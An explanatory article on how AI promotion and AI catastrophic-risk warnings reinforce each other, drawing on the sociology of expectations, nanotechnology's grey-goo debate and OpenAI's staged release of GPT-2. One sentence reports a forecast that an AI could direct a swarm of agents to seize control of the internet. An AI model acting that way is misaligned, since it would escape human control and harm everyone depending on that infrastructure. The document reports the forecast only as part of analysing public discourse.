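# How AI hype and AI risk concern reinforce each other in public discourse

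## The claim, its versions and the ideas behind it

In public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), promoters such as company founders and investors say the technology will soon transform work, science and the economy. Others warn that it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The two groups look like opponents, though some people belong to both. Many critics argue that the groups depend on each other, because both assume that AI is or soon will be immensely powerful and each makes the other easier to believe. Sociologists noticed something similar in biotechnology more than twenty years ago. Versions of the claim about AI range from the mild observation that the groups share assumptions to the accusation that companies frighten people in order to sell to them.

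A sentence from October 2026 shows how the same words can both promote AI and warn about it. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, had filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing included a letter from its founders to prospective shareholders. They wrote that building AI means harnessing cognition itself, and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." Ortutay (2026) quoted the line for the Associated Press in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

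The sentence can be read as a warning that the machine's power makes it dangerous. A machine that can do a great deal of thinking can do it for anyone, including people who want to build weapons, so its makers owe the public some care. The sentence can also be read as an advertisement, with the danger as evidence of power, since a product worth fearing must be able to do something. The people reading this letter were deciding whether to buy a stake in the company that makes it.

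Much of the rest of the filing can also be read more mundanely, as legal compliance. US law requires companies that sell shares to disclose what could go wrong, and lawyers have every reason to leave nothing out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic used this disclosure to tell investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Legal duty explains why such a list exists but does less to explain the list's length. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's. Legal duty also doesn't explain the founders' letter, which they addressed to buyers in their own voice.

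People on every side stretch the terms "hype" and "catastrophic-risk warning", so both need definitions here. Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available when the speaker makes them. A large claim is not hype if the evidence supports it, and a claim that was hype when made can still come true by luck. A catastrophic-risk warning is a public statement that AI could cause extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. A statement can be both hype and a warning, but the founders' sentence, taken alone, is arguably neither, since it names no particular harm and makes no claim precise enough to check.

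Three questions about a warning should be kept separate: whether it promotes a product, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it is true. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, a sincere founder can give an accurate warning that happens to sell subscriptions, and someone who gives a warning only for money can be right without believing it.

### Five versions of the claim

Critics who say that AI hype and fear reinforce each other may mean any of five things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

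The mildest version is the *shared premise*, which holds that promoters and warners rely on the same assumptions about AI's power and pace. It gains support if both groups cite the same test scores, growth curves and dates, so that a single disappointing result would weaken both groups' arguments. It loses support if warners base their concern on something else, such as people trusting weak systems too much, or if promoters accept that AI is powerful but reject the inference that it is therefore dangerous. That inference depends on unstated assumptions, such as that a capable system might pursue goals its makers did not choose, and promoters can make their case without them. Sharing a premise also doesn't discredit it. A drug's manufacturer and a doctor who warns about overdoses may both be right that the drug is strong.

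In a second version, the *promotional effect*, a warning makes a product seem more powerful, whatever the speaker intends. Testing this requires evidence from audiences. Experimenters could show one group a warning and another a neutral description, then ask both how capable the product is or what they would pay for it. Higher answers from the warned group would support this version. If that group instead trusted the product less, or wanted it off the market, the warning would have made the product less appealing. The same warning might impress an investor and repel a parent, so a result for one audience does not carry over to another.

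The *promotional intent* version of the claim adds a motive, which is that companies issue warnings to sell products or raise money. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing," which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) described as hyping its products "as so good that they're bad." The article was prompted by a blog post in which Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Anthropic published the post days after filing confidentially to go public.

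Timing of this sort is weak evidence of intent. A fast-growing company is nearly always about to launch something or raise money, and a slowdown is an odd thing to propose to people about to buy a growth stock. On the other hand, Anthropic made its suggestion conditional on agreement from its global peers and on a means of enforcement, so the suggestion committed it to little at the time. Internal messages planning a warning as publicity would be much stronger evidence, as would a company's silence whenever a warning might hurt sales. Warnings that speakers gave before they had anything to sell are evidence against intent. So are costly signals, meaning acts that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the warning, such as giving up shares in order to speak.

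Some critics see a different motive, *regulatory advantage*. They say companies issue warnings to obtain rules that suit them or to draw attention away from present harms. A critic who makes this charge should be able to point to a rule that suits the company, such as one that large firms can afford to follow but small ones cannot, or one that governs hypothetical future systems but not today's products. The charge is weaker if a company backs rules that cost it more than its rivals and keeps backing them after legislators have written the details. The distraction claim needs a separate test, which is whether attention to existing harms falls as catastrophic warnings increase. Researchers can measure both.

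The last idea is the *credibility cost*, the loss of belief in later safety arguments when earlier warnings look exaggerated or self-interested. Biotechnology raised a similar worry. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, quoted a commentator on inflated claims about genetics who feared that "the public will soon stop listening." This loss of belief can occur alongside the promotional effect, in which warnings convince people that a technology is powerful, even though the two seem contradictory. Belief may rise first and fall later, or rise among investors and fall among legislators. The best supporting evidence would come from surveying the same people before and after a failed warning and finding that they discount the next one. Evidence against the idea would be speakers who keep their standing after giving warnings, or gain standing because events prove them right.

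### How the loop runs

The word "reinforce" implies a loop. It can begin when a laboratory announces that a new model can do some task, or soon will. People who fear a catastrophe take the announcement as evidence. They can now attach a date to a danger they had argued for in principle, which gives them a reason to demand action at once. Their warnings in turn help promoters by serving as testimony to what the product can do. An outside critic has no obvious reason to flatter the product, so an alarmed account of its abilities may persuade people whom the maker's own advertising would not. A warning from the maker ought to count for less, although it can still sound like an admission.

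News coverage, investment and policy lead from one round of claims to the next. Ortutay's article is a small example. Alongside the risks in the share filing, she reminded readers of a warning from the month before by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and use them to seize control of the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away. The warning alarms readers who worry about safety, and it also gives investors a dated forecast of what the industry's products will be able to do. Investors' money then pays for computing power and staff, which companies use to build a stronger model and make a new capability claim.

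*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) points to military and policy circles that compare artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task a person can, with nuclear technology. The comparison is frightening, and it also turns AI companies into strategic assets and helps justify aggressive investment, such as the $500 billion Stargate project that President Trump endorsed.

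This loop can form without anyone planning it, and it can spread true claims as easily as false ones. But each link is a separate claim about cause and effect, and any of them can be wrong. Brown gave an early description of the mechanism in biotechnology, where risk and opportunity were "inflating one another in equal measure." The same article also describes a counterexample. Industry visionaries had foreseen a revolution in food production, but they had to come to terms with sceptical Western consumers who wanted something else from nature and from their food. This resistance seems to have reduced the technology's prospects. Frightening people about a product is not a reliable way to sell it, and a critic who says it works for AI needs to show why AI is different.

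Vocabulary contributes to both AI hype and concern about AI risk. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines everyday words that AI researchers have redefined for technical use. The paper calls this pattern strategic polysemy when speakers benefit from keeping several meanings available. It defines *glosslighting* as using a technically redefined term to evoke its familiar meaning, while keeping the narrow definition to fall back on if someone objects.

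One of their examples is "reasoning." A well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was actually reasoning, but its title said the method "elicits reasoning." Another is "alignment," which suggests moral harmony between machines and people in a policy debate but usually means something much narrower in the laboratory, such as training a model on people's stated preferences. "Agent" similarly suits both people selling AI and people alarmed by it, because an engineer can use it for a program that carries out several steps with software tools, while everyone else takes it to mean somebody with purposes.

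LaCroix and colleagues say that "strategic" does not require an intention to deceive. Speakers may sincerely hold one meaning while institutions reward them for the ambiguity. Their analysis is therefore relevant to the promotional effect much more than to promotional intent. It also depends on the everyday meaning being false. If a system does what the ordinary word describes, the word informs people without exaggerating. LaCroix and colleagues assume that artificial intelligence, in the sense companies advertise, does not exist, but both its promoters and the people who warn about its risks dispute that assumption.

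### How a promise turns into an obligation

The fullest account of how talk about the future changes the present comes from science and technology studies, the social science of how research and innovation get done. The sociology of expectations developed within this field around 2000. Harro van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), is an early source. Van Lente argued that promises turn into requirements, and his cases included the worldwide race for high-definition television.

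*On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, by Joly, describes how a promise becomes a requirement in stages. At first there are several options. Then somebody promises that one of them will solve a problem. Funders and firms who accept the promise commit money, and others begin to fear that they will arrive late. By then, developing the technology has become something that a government or a company must do, and the neglected options have stalled for lack of support. Joly argues that the promise needs both legitimacy and credibility to work. Legitimacy comes from an urgent and widely recognised problem, and credibility comes from the record and connections of the people making the promise. A warning of catastrophe can supply the urgency. If dangerous AI is coming anyway, an audience may conclude that responsible people should build it first.

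Joly also suggests, without measuring it, that wider claims for an innovation provoke a stronger counter-narrative. This is the first half of the loop, applied to innovations in general.

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), describes expectations as generative because they guide work, attract investment and define each participant's role. An investor who backs a vision expects results from researchers, the researchers expect patience from the investor, and a regulator who has prepared for the technology expects it to arrive. These expectations can form without a signed agreement. Nerlich (2017), in *Promises, promises, promises*, quotes van Lente and colleagues on how expectations build "mutually binding obligations and agendas".

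People in this field call such expectations *performative*, a word that misleads newcomers. Nerlich, who writes about language and science, traces it to the philosopher J. L. Austin. Someone who says "I promise to feed the cat" makes a promise by saying it, and now has a duty. Sociologists of expectations use the word more loosely, for a statement about the future that helps bring about what it describes by moving money, talent or policy, even if nobody in particular has promised anything.

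She begins with an argument on Twitter about geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. David Keith had written that the technique was cheap and technically easy, and Jack Stilgoe, who works in science and technology studies, treated this as a promise. The writer Oliver Morton objected that the word "promise" implied Keith would be morally at fault if events turned out otherwise, and pointed out that Keith's book goes straight on to the dangers. Both had a point, since Keith had promised nothing and had warned his readers, but some of them could still have come away wanting to invest.

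A "performative" statement can help bring about what it describes, but it doesn't always do so. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, insist on separating representations of the future from events, since "the past is littered with failed futures." *performing performativity debates and concerns* (2022), an essay on the website of the political theorist Carol Bacchi, cites the philosopher Judith Butler, who wrote that theoretical models bring about what they describe "only under certain conditions, and with no degree of predictability," and that there are "misfires."

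Whether a prediction can fulfil itself depends largely on what it is about. Joly recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that collapses because people predict its collapse. Belief alone can bring a bank down because it runs on its depositors' confidence. Belief was not enough to make animal-to-human transplants work. Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives who remembered the early 1990s, when pig organs for human patients seemed imminent. One British company foresaw clinical trials in 1996. Researchers expected no major obstacles once they had overcome the body's first, violent rejection of the organ, but they met further immune barriers that investors' confidence could not remove.

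AI falls somewhere between the examples of the bank and the pig kidney. Expectations of powerful AI attract researchers and money for computing power, which makes powerful AI more likely, but they cannot guarantee that a method works. Warnings are further complicated because people who heed one may prevent the harm, and the warning then looks exaggerated. Anyone measuring lost credibility has to allow for that.

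In the animal-transplant study, Brown and Michael also observe that entrepreneurs can profit immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and policymakers bear the later failure. Brown gives the example of Iceland, where many citizens invested large sums in deCODE, a company with rights to commercialise the nation's genetic data, and saw the shares fall to less than a tenth of their original value. Brown and Michael also borrow Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough." People who do the laboratory work feel uncertain because they know how shaky it is, those who only use the results feel surer, and hostile outsiders are uncertain again. Scientists who also run companies move between these positions, and are cautious in the laboratory but confident in front of investors. Several leaders of AI companies are in that situation, and a listener cannot easily tell which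 role they are speaking in.

The sociology of expectations does not determine who is right. Brown and Michael recommend looking *at* the future, as something that people use in the present, rather than *into* it. This lets them study a promise without first deciding whether to believe it. It also means that an exaggerated forecast and an accurate one can look identical in their account, since both raise money and keep allies committed.

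### Criti-hype and deep hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, turned the argument on critics. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* he coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology's power and presents that power as a danger. His clearest example is social media. Authors and film-makers, including those behind the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*, described platforms that could steer what people think and do. Platforms sell advertisers that same power, and Vinsel objected that the critics had assumed it was real instead of asking how well targeted advertising works. His complaint resembles an older one about "speculative ethics" from the debates over nanotechnology.

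Vice's *big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all*, the page for a podcast with Vinsel, applied the term "criti-hype" to warnings that AI could cause human extinction, quipping that people say such things "when they're selling something." That goes further than the essay's central point, because a critic can repeat an inflated claim in good faith and with nothing to sell. Criti-hype by itself supports the idea that critics and promoters share a premise, and perhaps that the criticism promotes the technology, but it tells us little about motive. Vinsel himself later worried about the harm to research. In a 2024 follow-up, summarised in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that scholars who publicly decry technology's harms go on to study the latest emerging technology, even though few people use it yet and it is not hurting anyone.

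The advice is sensible if the emerging technology stays marginal, but if it becomes important, the scholars who started early will have been the useful ones. Vinsel's social media case is strong because researchers can test whether targeted advertising changes behaviour, so a critic who ignored the evidence has no excuse. There is less evidence about a technology that does not exist yet, so the charge against its critics is weaker.

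Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype from *deep hype*. Ordinary hype gathers around a product or a breakthrough, and disappointment follows if the product fails. Deep hype is long-lasting overpromising about the transformation of civilisation. Its promises reach so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them in the present, so people are never quite disappointed, and money and attention keep coming.

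Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty that keep AGI in this state. Four concern what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will come and what it would be worth. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. The paper cites differing forecasts of when AGI will come. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote of "a few thousand days" to superintelligence, and soon afterwards Amodei thought that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or might take much longer. This uncertainty about timing keeps AGI close enough to justify spending but far enough away to excuse the lack of results.

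Belsunces Gonçalves treats fears of existential risk as part of deep hype and calls them "wishful worries," a phrase the paper credits to David Brock. It means imagined threats that overshadow urgent present ones. On this account, such worries make technology leaders look like guardians of humanity and help to justify leaving control with a few of them. The best illustration is Worldcoin, a company Altman co-founded that offers an identity and payment system for a world full of AI. It offers a remedy for dangers that come from technology Altman's other company is building.

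The account has two weaknesses. Early in the paper, Belsunces Gonçalves reports that researchers disagree about whether AGI is feasible, and cites some who think that language models already amount to it. The discussion section then describes AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible," without establishing this in between. About a year later, Ortutay could refer in passing, in a wire story, to "increasingly powerful systems that solve problems beyond human capacity." The paper also places the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, when it came about eight weeks before. This error matters because the order of events is part of the evidence for which statements set off others.

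Some of the promises can be checked, although "AGI will benefit all of humanity" cannot. Legg's estimate includes a year, so a reader with an agreed definition of AGI could judge before long whether it was right.

Neither Vinsel nor Belsunces Gonçalves gives a test for telling hype from a correct forecast. A critic must already know that the promoter's claim is inflated to call a warning criti-hype, and must already doubt that the promised technology will arrive to call a promise deep hype. People who correctly forecast a large technological change early on would have looked, for some years, much like those both writers criticise.

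Four questions, put to each case in turn, do some of the work that a test would do:

- What did the speaker claim, how precisely, and what evidence was there for it at the time?
- Who gained from the claim and who paid for it, whether in money, attention, favourable rules or a lost position?
- What did the evidence later show, including evidence that people acted on the warning and so changed the outcome?
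- What happened to the speaker's credibility, and with which audience?

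## An earlier case, nanotechnology from 1986 to 2007

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, prompted both promises and alarm a generation before the current argument about AI, and enough time has passed to see how it turned out. Both the promises and the alarm came largely from one man's idea for a hypothetical machine.

### The assembler

K. Eric Drexler was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Its central idea was the molecular assembler, a device that would position reactive molecules so that they bonded where a designer wanted. An assembler would join molecules under computer control, whereas ordinary chemistry mostly mixes them in a liquid and lets them collide at random. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists what Drexler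 expected to follow, including precise manufacturing without pollution, something approaching immortality and the colonisation of the solar system.

A single assembler could never finish anything large, because it would place only a few molecules at a time. In 1986 Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. If a machine copies itself and every copy does the same, there are about a thousand machines after ten rounds and about a billion after thirty. This doubling made abundance plausible, since the factory would multiply at almost no cost, but it also made the machine frightening. In the chapter "Engines of Destruction," Drexler described artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." People in the field came to call this scenario grey goo.

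Unlike the promise, the fear depended on the assumption that somebody would build a replicator able to live on whatever it found outdoors. Drexler (2006) pointed out in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that his original book had described sensibly designed replicators as "useful but harmless" because they would depend on specially prepared materials, a point most readers seem to have forgotten.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) gave his motive as fear that the public would be so taken with cures for cancer and an end to fossil fuels that it would ignore the risks. This is his own account, written 18 years later, but he had no assembler to sell in 1986. He later co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies, and the institute needed people to take the prospect seriously. The scenario had been in circulation for 14 years when Robert Freitas presented *Some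 Limits to Global Ecophagy* in 2000 as a first attempt to assess the danger quantitatively.

### Money and alarm in 2000

The word "nanotechnology" spread faster than any work on assemblers. Drexler recalled that scientists who already studied thin coatings, fibres and small particles found that interest in their research multiplied when they used the new name. In January 2000 President Clinton proposed a National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began the following year. According to the historian W. Patrick McCray, government and commercial investment soared after Clinton and other leaders endorsed the field. By 2004 US federal agencies were giving researchers almost a billion dollars a year. Officials and companies projected a trillion-dollar market within a decade.

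The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians mistakenly thought they were investing in Drexler's molecular manufacturing, when the industry actually aimed to make products such as stain-free trousers. The magazine sided with Drexler, and its account of what legislators thought was partly guesswork. If that account was right, Drexler's vision helped to raise money for research that had little to do with it.

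Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the best-known warning that spring, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). In it he described how his opinion had changed. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and felt calm because he expected abundance in due course. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 another physicist, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers. He now thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years."

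Joy's story shows how one person can pass from hype to fear, since he was alarmed by news that was encouraging for investors. In the same paragraph as his forecast, he predicted that molecular electronics would become enormously lucrative within the decade and draw money into all of nanotechnology. The inference was weak, because Hasslacher's news concerned only a circuit made of molecules, which is a long way from a machine that copies itself.

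Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimistic predictions had unsettled Joy, opposed this. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) called the developments inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. The two men disagreed about what to do, but both expected these technologies to arrive, a premise that hype and risk concern share.

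Promotional intent is harder to find here. Markoff (2000) described Joy as breaking ranks with a customarily optimistic industry, and Joy complained that "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers." Sun sold computers, not assemblers. But Joy's standing as an engineer probably made both his warning and his timetable more believable, whether or not he wanted that.

### The research leaders' answer

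Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, was a leading advocate of the national research programme. In the exchange that Baum introduced for *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology. By the time of the exchange, though, he had decided that assemblers were physically impossible.

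Smalley had set out two objections in Scientific American in 2001. An assembler's "fingers" would consist of atoms, so the number needed to control a reaction could not fit in the space where it happens. They would also be sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler, like enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, could position molecules without gripping every atom.

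Smalley took up the comparison, writing that enzymes work in water and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. He asked what would replace the water. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Small conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry environment, preventing most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, unless a carefully shaped group of surrounding atoms guides it. Such a group would be very much like an enzyme, he argued, so the limits of working in water would apply again.

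Neither man could settle the matter, because no assembler existed to examine. Drexler relied on calculations, and Smalley on a chemist's knowledge of how often reactions go wrong. Drexler later presented a 2006 review by the US National Research Council as a return to realism. But the words he quoted from it, that the performance of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence," seem to favor neither man.

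Smalley also thought that talk of danger threatened public support for the field. He described a visit to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek." He read the 30 best. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most expressed deep worry about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty prize essays are a poor survey, but their writers were enthusiastic about nanotechnology despite their fear.

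Drexler, by contrast, wrote that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative, and that failing to develop molecular manufacturing "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament." He used a warning to argue for funding, much as others later argued for building powerful AI before a rival does.

Drexler's case for molecular manufacturing did not persuade the people who controlled the budget. When Congress wrote a nanotechnology bill in 2003, a planned study of molecular manufacturing became a study of "molecular self-assembly," a more conventional kind of chemistry. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quoted Mark Modzelewski of the alliance, an industry group, as saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions." By Drexler's account, the founders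 of the National Nanotechnology Initiative invited no speaker on his idea and spent no money on it, and it stayed taboo in the United States for a decade. Drexler was aggrieved, but a later article in The New Atlantis also found that none of the initiative's billions had gone to his kind of nanotechnology, even after the 2006 review had called for exploratory experiments.

Drexler's explanation for this is plausible. People who worked on particles and coatings could not deliver the miracles the public expected, and they were not about to release the swarms of destructive robots it feared. Dismissing the whole idea as nonsense freed them from both the hopes and the fears. They kept the name and the funding, while Drexler, whose book had made the name popular, lost his standing with them.

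He revised the scenario himself in a June 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix. They argued that desktop-sized factories with no self-copying parts would be simpler and more efficient than swarms of replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. The announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), still acknowledged that the laws of physics permit such replicators.

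Drexler now called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" and wished he had given it a duller name. He did not withdraw his claims about the technology's power, and said the main danger was what people would deliberately do with it in a world of economic and strategic competition. He also admitted that he should have described the desktop factory sooner. Researchers had begun to abandon small replicators more than ten years before the public heard this correction.

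### Nearer risks

While people argued about replicators, companies and laboratories were already making nanoparticles, and toxicologists did not know how the particles would behave in the body. Events in Britain only partly support the claim that fears about remote risks draw attention away from problems like this one.

In 2003, remarks by Prince Charles set off headlines about robots turning the planet into grey goo, a member of the official working group on nanotechnology recalled in Physics World. That year the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the technology. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of business, thought the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had wanted eminent scientists to declare it safe and so "park" the controversy.

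The scientists easily separated the two dangers. At a workshop described in the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible, while some experts wanted more research into the health risks of nanotubes and other particles. The final report, published in July 2004, identified an immediate need for research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and recommended rules to control exposure, according to the summary in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004). The panel also rejected extreme hopes, such as the elimination of cancer, according to Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution*.

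So in Britain the dismissal of grey goo came with more official attention to nanoparticles. The headlines may even have helped by prompting ministers to seek advice on nanotechnology, though they might have sought it anyway. Drexler complained that grey goo had diverted attention from serious issues, but he named research strategy and international competition, not toxic particles.

### "If and then"

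The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the most careful version of the distraction argument. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is mainly about human enhancement, such as brain implants and unlimited lifespans, but it applies the argument to molecular manufacturing too. It describes a kind of sentence that begins with something that might happen and ends with a duty that people have now. For example, *if* molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, *then* we must prepare for an age of global abundance. By the end of the sentence, the possibility is treated as a given, and anyone who questions it appears to be shirking that duty.

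One of his examples is ageing. If people could conquer it, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. That is a reasonable question about an imaginary world, but some advocates turned it into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in deaths.

Another example comes from a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through a computer. The communication rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and according to the draft minutes, similar progress might bring it close to that of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the minutes included no discussion of whether the trend would hold. He also doubted that spelling by effort of concentration and communicating thoughts were stages of the same progression.

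Nordmann believed that ethical concern was scarce and that speculation wasted it. He blamed opponents of enhancement as much as its promoters, because a moral objection to an imagined future also makes that future more credible. His complaint came 14 years before Vinsel's similar criticism of "criti-hype". He and Arie Rip repeated it in 2009, and Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009) reported their view that ethicists tended to play along with promoters' grand visions. Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where the public and politicians became convinced that the trend was real before they looked for ways to slow it.

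An obvious objection is that ethics comes too late if it waits for certainty. Once a technology's effects are beyond doubt, companies have built the factories and the public has fewer choices. Sainsbury made a related point the day after the 2004 report. Semiconductor Digest's *Latest UK findings call for caution, regulation, research* (2004) quoted him as saying that debate had to happen "upstream," while new areas were still emerging. Nordmann had a partial answer. He thought ethicists could meanwhile examine the promises themselves, and ask who was making them and which research deserved money. That is good advice when the promises are false, but somebody also needs to have thought about the consequences in case they are true.

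Others argue that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves some preparation even if it is unlikely, which is why people insure their houses. But insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and nobody had such a figure for grey goo. Without one, a person can justify almost any precaution by imagining a bad enough disaster.

As a compromise, the philosopher Armin Grunwald argued that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology if writers make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on, and that nobody should mistake it for applied ethics. The history of grey goo suggests that writers can only partly control how people understand their speculation, since Drexler meant his scenario as a worst case for readers to consider, but schoolchildren heard it as a forecast.

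### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nordmann's examples of incredible futures included AI. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false." Nordmann treated this as a trick that turned uncertainty into a reason for concern. Bostrom's caution looks much better now than it did in 2007, while no one has yet built an assembler. Nordmann's argument gave readers no way to tell in advance which of the two ideas would hold up better.

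The largest difference is that AI systems exist. Drexler and Smalley argued about a machine that nobody had built, whereas anyone who doubts a company's claim about a model can often test the model. Warnings about AI can therefore start from measured abilities and their recorded rate of growth, which is closer to the position Nordmann approved of on global warming. However, a forecast that a later system will escape human control still contains an "if," and tests of present systems provide only indirect evidence about it.

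In nanotechnology, the people who depended on funding saw the warning of catastrophe as a threat to that funding and tried to discredit the man who had given it. Leaders of several AI companies, by contrast, issue such warnings themselves while raising far larger sums.

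## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the full version because it feared misuse, and newspapers reported that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release." OpenAI released the full version nine months later, after finding little sign of misuse, and critics have since often cited the episode as an example of an AI company raising a false alarm.

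OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in the blog post *Better language models and their implications* (2019). According to the post, the laboratory trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model continues a passage by predicting a likely next word, adding it and repeating the process. Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

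OpenAI gave GPT-2 an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and it wrote a story featuring a biologist from the University of La Paz. In *OpenAI's GPT-2* (KDnuggets, 2019), a researcher wrote that he was "pretty shocked" by the result. In late 2016, he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single plausible sentence. He had interned at OpenAI, but many people with no such connection were just as surprised.

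### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology." It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. All of these require a person who wants to do harm. OpenAI was warning about misuse, although people often retell the announcement as if it were a warning about catastrophic risk.

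OpenAI also hedged its warning, calling the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and saying, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today." It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give them time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI was fairly candid about the model's weaknesses, too, saying that it took a few tries to get a good sample, that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time even on familiar topics, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

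### How the wording hardened

OpenAI's post does not contain the words "too dangerous." WIRED's headline used "Too Dangerous to Make Public," which Changelog's *A response to OpenAI's new dangerous text generator* described as the magazine's interpretation of OpenAI's statements. The day after the announcement, The Independent's headline attributed the phrase to OpenAI: *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) was more careful, using "may be." TechRadar used "deemed too dangerous to release" above an article that began more mildly, saying the system could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

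By November, news coverage was attributing the paraphrase to OpenAI itself. Slashdot (2019) carried a headline from The Verge about the AI that OpenAI "said was too dangerous to share." A later essay from Arrowsmith Press claimed that OpenAI had told the technology press GPT-2 was "too dangerous to make public," but that wording was WIRED's. The essay also quoted a Guardian headline, "Brace for the Robot Apocalypse?", which suggested a much greater danger than spam and fake news.

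The danger that journalists reported was OpenAI's own reason for withholding the model. OpenAI had also courted coverage. Fortune (2025) recalled that the company gave selected news outlets a demonstration version while it kept the full model from the public. In an interview with The Verge, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), OpenAI's policy director compared the technology to the face-swapping programs behind deepfakes, which people had used to make non-consensual pornography. Editors supplied the famous phrase, which left out OpenAI's uncertainty about whether withholding the model was right.

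When the episode resurfaced in June 2026, the phrase was credited to Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Amodei co-wrote the February post with six others, so he shares responsibility for the decision and the reasons given for it. But the post does not contain the phrase. He may have used it in an interview, but anyone who attributes it to him should be able to cite that interview.

### Nine months of evidence

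OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2. In May it announced that it would publish larger ones in stages, a method it called staged release, and study the effects of each before deciding on the next. It gave these reasons for going ahead:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
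| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | It had found useful applications and no attempts at misuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | The text was only slightly more convincing than before, and strong evidence of misuse was still lacking |

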